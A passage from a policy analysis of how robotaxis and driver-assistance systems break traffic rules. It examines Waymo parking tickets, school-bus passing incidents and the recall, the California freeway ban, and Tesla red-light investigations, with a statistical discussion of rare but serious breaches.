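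There is also a dispute about who should make the decision at the time. German law requires the technical supervisor to be a natural person. The government reasoned that a company's internal organisation might otherwise interfere with the supervisor's duties. Bitkom wants companies to be eligible too, so that they can divide the work among staff and run larger fleets. A reasonable compromise would let a company hold the role if it recorded which employee approved each manoeuvre. If no employee were named, decisions could come to favour whatever clears the queue of waiting vehicles fastest.

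The supervisors' records could also show road authorities which lines and signs need changing.

The table shows who can currently authorise a breach in each system.

| System and situation | Who may authorise the breach? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: a light stuck on red | Nobody, unless a police officer is directing traffic | The regulator may decide afterwards whether to act |
| Britain: speeding up to escape a collision | Nobody; the company would have to rely on necessity | After the event |
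| Germany: no lawful way to continue | The technical supervisor | Once the vehicle has stopped, if the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety |
| Germany: an imminent collision | Nobody at that moment; the accident-avoidance system acts | Federal officials approve the vehicle beforehand |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | National traffic law decides; the approval authority examines the manufacturer's evidence | Before approval, from the end of January 2027 at the earliest |
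| California: an emergency scene | A police officer who gives the vehicle a direct instruction | At the scene |
| California: any other breach | Nobody, though an officer may choose not to issue a notice | After the event |

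## What do robotaxi violations show?

California's notices of noncompliance are new, but parking tickets, school bus cameras and other drivers' videos have documented violations by American robotaxis for years. These records show which rules the vehicles break and, in a few cases, why.

Three kinds of error can lead a vehicle to break a mandatory rule, and each needs a different repair.

| Error | What happens at a stopped school bus | Repair |
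|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The software misses the bus's extended stop arm | Better detection |
| Misclassification | It detects the stop arm but does not treat stopping as mandatory | A correct label for the rule |
| Misranking | It treats stopping as mandatory but lets another aim outweigh it | A different priority order |

A company can also break a rule on purpose, as Tesla did when it programmed rolling stops. The software then has no error to fix, so the company has to change its policy.

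Records of robotaxi violations are almost entirely about mandatory rules, because robotaxis don't get tickets for following a lorry more closely than the handbook recommends or for failing to take turns at a merge.

### Parking tickets in San Francisco and Austin

Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. Gazetteer SF obtained the city's data and published it in *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), and Maxwell (2026) breaks it down in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*. The fines for the 8,309 tickets from January 2025 to 17 July 2026 came to $957,008, or about $115 each. The pace rose from 80 tickets a week in 2025 to about 146 a week in 2026, partly because the fleet grew.

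The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in a space reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Other tickets were for obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. All of these rules are mandatory, but breaking some does more harm than breaking others. Blocking a bike lane forces cyclists into traffic, while stopping in an empty tour-bus space may inconvenience nobody.

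Waymo's cars got 577 of the tickets, about one a day, at one stretch of kerb at 85 North Point Street, near Pier 39. The tickets don't show what the software got wrong. The cars may have misread a sign there at first, but Waymo could have learned this from the first few tickets and marked the address on its map as a place not to stop. Misperception therefore can't explain why the company let the cars keep stopping there.

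Austin's much smaller record has a similar pattern. More than three-quarters of Waymo's tickets there were for one kind of parking violation, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). Popa's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (2026) identifies the violation as stopping in tow-away zones and puts the total fines at $9,325. One car also parked in a disabled space.

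Waymo may be treating fines as the price of breaking a mandatory rule. The blogger Ottenheimer (2026) argues in *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites* that a fine that doesn't change behaviour is really a permit. The argument depends on the average cost of an illegal stop, which depends on how often the cars get caught.

If 1,000 cars each made 50 stops a day in San Francisco and one stop in twenty were illegal, there would be 2,500 illegal stops a day. At the 2026 pace of about 21 tickets a day, fines would average roughly one dollar per illegal stop, which is less than many passengers would pay to avoid a short walk. If only one stop in 200 were illegal, the average would be nearly ten dollars, which might well deter a company trying to limit its costs. Waymo could show which estimate is closer by publishing how often its cars stop illegally.

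Paying the fines doesn't prove that Waymo regards them as a price, because everyone who gets a ticket is supposed to pay. Its spokesperson Chris Bonelli said the company was working to improve its parking. But Waymo kept getting tickets, and at a faster rate, so the fines have worked like a price whatever the company intends. Gerdes and Thornton observed that human drivers also treat traffic laws as a cost. But a $115 fine matters to a human driver, and most would stop parking at an address after the second or third ticket.

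The city could raise the fines or paint a legal loading zone near Pier 39, where passengers clearly want to get in and out. Waymo could also move the pick-up point round the corner without waiting for the city to act.

### Passing stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped, which directly protects the children.

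In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars wrongly ranked keeping out of a school bus's way above staying stopped for it. In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm retracted. The car evidently detected the bus, since it slowed down.

Waymo reported that the feature for keeping out of the way had caused no known trouble around school buses until the August 2025 change to the prediction software. The faulty ranking had therefore been harmless only because the situation that exposed it had not arisen. Tests of the ranking before the change could have found nothing wrong, so engineers need to repeat such tests whenever they change another part of the software.

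The federal investigation began in October 2025 with one widely reported incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes a car that came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car passed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, then turned left around it and drove past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach complied with every applicable school-bus law. It also asked when a car might pass a stopped bus, in effect requesting the exceptions in Waymo's priority order.

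The Austin school district counted 19 violations in the autumn of 2025, about 1.5 a week. The district complained in its letter that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo finished installing the correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles only on 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software. In one of the five cases, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

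The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to, in an email of 24 November titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. The vehicles stayed on the road after Waymo announced its recall, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025). Waymo would have lost a few hours of business a day by pausing at those times, but the pause would have protected children even if the engineers had misunderstood the cause of the violations.

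An incident in January 2026 had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

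This was a human misperception. Changing the priority order would not have prevented it, because the car acted on a false report that the rule did not apply. A better safeguard would be for the car to stay still while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. A mistake would then usually cause only a short delay.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did, so human drivers are evidently not a good model here. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often people pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps show how much danger Waymo's cars add, but Texas law still applies to drivers who break it less often than average.

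In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry has not yet established what caused them. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). If violations have fallen as well as citations, Waymo's later changes may have worked even though the first correction did not.

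### Police hold back traffic on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway, holding back traffic while debris was in the road. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars*, describes a driverless Waymo that approached the line of waiting cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Video shows an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. The Waymo eventually waited with the other cars.

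Moving into an open lane to pass slower traffic would normally have been legal, but it is illegal during a traffic break because a police officer's direction overrides the ordinary rules of the road. The Highway Code and Dutch law also put officers above signs and signals, because an officer can respond to something that no sign or map shows, such as a person on foot in the carriageway. At 65 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 85 metres to stop, so anyone clearing debris depends on the traffic staying back.

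The cause of the Waymo's behaviour is unknown. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that the car could not recognize the blockade, which would be a misperception. But the software may have recognized the patrol cars without treating their movements as an order, which would be a misclassification. Or it may have recognized the order but given higher priority to making progress. The hesitation on the video fits all three explanations, and only the car's records could show which is right.

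Five days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Associated Press). The patrol cars were only part of the reason. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three Waymos had driven into a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November, and that the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not stopped. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and in June it described more than a dozen such incursions to federal regulators.

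A temporary instruction overrode the permanent rules in both November incidents. Cones can close a lane that the map shows as open, and a patrol car can stop traffic on a road with no red light. A company can add permanent rules to the map before the journey, but the vehicle has to detect temporary ones as it drives and rank them above the mapped rules.

Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated". But it stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

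The ban had a much larger effect than the parking fines. Parking violations continued after more than 8,000 tickets, while one permit change ended a whole service within days. A company can pay a fine and keep operating, which a ban prevents. A ban would be disproportionate for parking in a tour-bus space, but it makes sense where the next mistake could kill a road worker.

### Tesla's driving software and red lights

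In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, the system that had earlier performed rolling stops. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of them, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle, and four of those collisions injured people. These figures come from Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

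These rules are all mandatory, and few other rules have a more obvious link to safety. Some owners complained that the system misread traffic lights, which would be misperception. Others said that it did not stop fully at red lights, which could have several causes. Nobody has published an explanation that covers all 58 reports. Tesla updated the software in the week the investigation opened but did not immediately comment. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable risk to safety.

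A human driver was supposed to watch the road and intervene, so a crash usually required both the software and the driver to fail. The count of 14 crashes excludes every red light that the software would have run if the driver had not braked in time. It can't be compared directly with the record of a robotaxi, which has nobody in the driving seat to correct it.

Tesla also runs driverless taxis, and regulators are considering whether they exceed the speed limit near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the allegation, which covers about 1,000 vehicles, comes from a petition that NHTSA was still reviewing in October 2026. If the allegation is true, the cars need better detection if they missed signs, or a different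 driving policy if they were designed to keep up with speeding traffic.

### Fewer injuries, more tickets

Waymo's cars have a very good crash record. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026.

A robotaxi fleet can get thousands of parking tickets and still injure few people, because most injuries don't come from illegal parking. Many come from drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, which software never is, or who drive too fast for the conditions. A fleet can therefore become much safer than human drivers while breaking some laws more often than they do, so judging Waymo only by its tickets would badly underestimate its safety.

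A car can also hurt someone without obviously breaking a rule. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. A car at 20 mph needs about 11 metres to stop, so it can obey the speed limit and still hit a child who appears 10 metres ahead. The duty of care might require a lower speed outside a school at drop-off time, when children are likely to run out.

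The double-parked SUV also shows that a parking offence can contribute to an injury without appearing in the offender's crash record. If a double-parked Waymo hid a child from another driver, who then hit the child, the Waymo might not count as involved in the crash. The 82 per cent figure would leave out such harm, though nobody knows how much of it there is.

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also pointed out that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). That is a strong reason to want Waymos on the road, but it does little to justify tolerating illegal passes, because the company can correct its software and keep the rest of its safety advantage.

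### Rare and serious breaches

The average across all injury crashes is a poor measure of the risk of any rare kind. Suppose that one in 100 injury crashes by human drivers happens when someone illegally passes a school bus. If three of Waymo's 18 crashes were of that kind, its cars would be three times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses, and the overall reduction would still be 82 per cent.

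A clean record may not reveal the danger either. Suppose human drivers hit a child while illegally passing a school bus once in every billion miles. If such collisions are independent of each other and a fleet should expect $\lambda$ of them over a given distance, the chance that it has none is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda}$$

The table applies this to 270 million miles.

| Danger compared with human drivers | Expected collisions | Chance of none |
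|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.27 | 76% |
| Three times as high | 0.81 | 44% |
| Ten times as high | 2.7 | 7% |

A fleet three times as dangerous as human drivers would have a nearly 50% chance of a clean record, but the danger would become clear as the fleet grew. Maxwell reports that Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000. If each car drove 150 miles a day, the larger fleet would cover about 1.1 billion miles a year. At three times the human rate, it would hit about three children a year while passing school buses.

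The same average is also weak evidence about freeway driving. Only five of Waymo's areas had freeway service, so its cars probably drove most of the 270 million miles on other roads. The two incidents that led to the ban happened after the period the analysis covers.

One breach can be fatal even if thousands like it were harmless. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirmed that its driver-assistance software was on. The driver broke the same rule as the driver in the philosophers' desert example, where nobody else was present. This car again had a human driver, and a single death can't establish how often the software makes such mistakes.

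Violations happen more often than deaths, so regulators can use them as an earlier warning if they know how often the vehicles had a chance to commit them. Nineteen violations in 2,000 encounters with stopped school buses would be about one in a hundred, while 19 in 200,000 would be about one in ten thousand. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in December 2025. The public has neither that figure nor the total number of incidents, which is hidden in the regulator's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA should publish both so that parents and school districts can see, before a child is hurt, whether the rate is falling.
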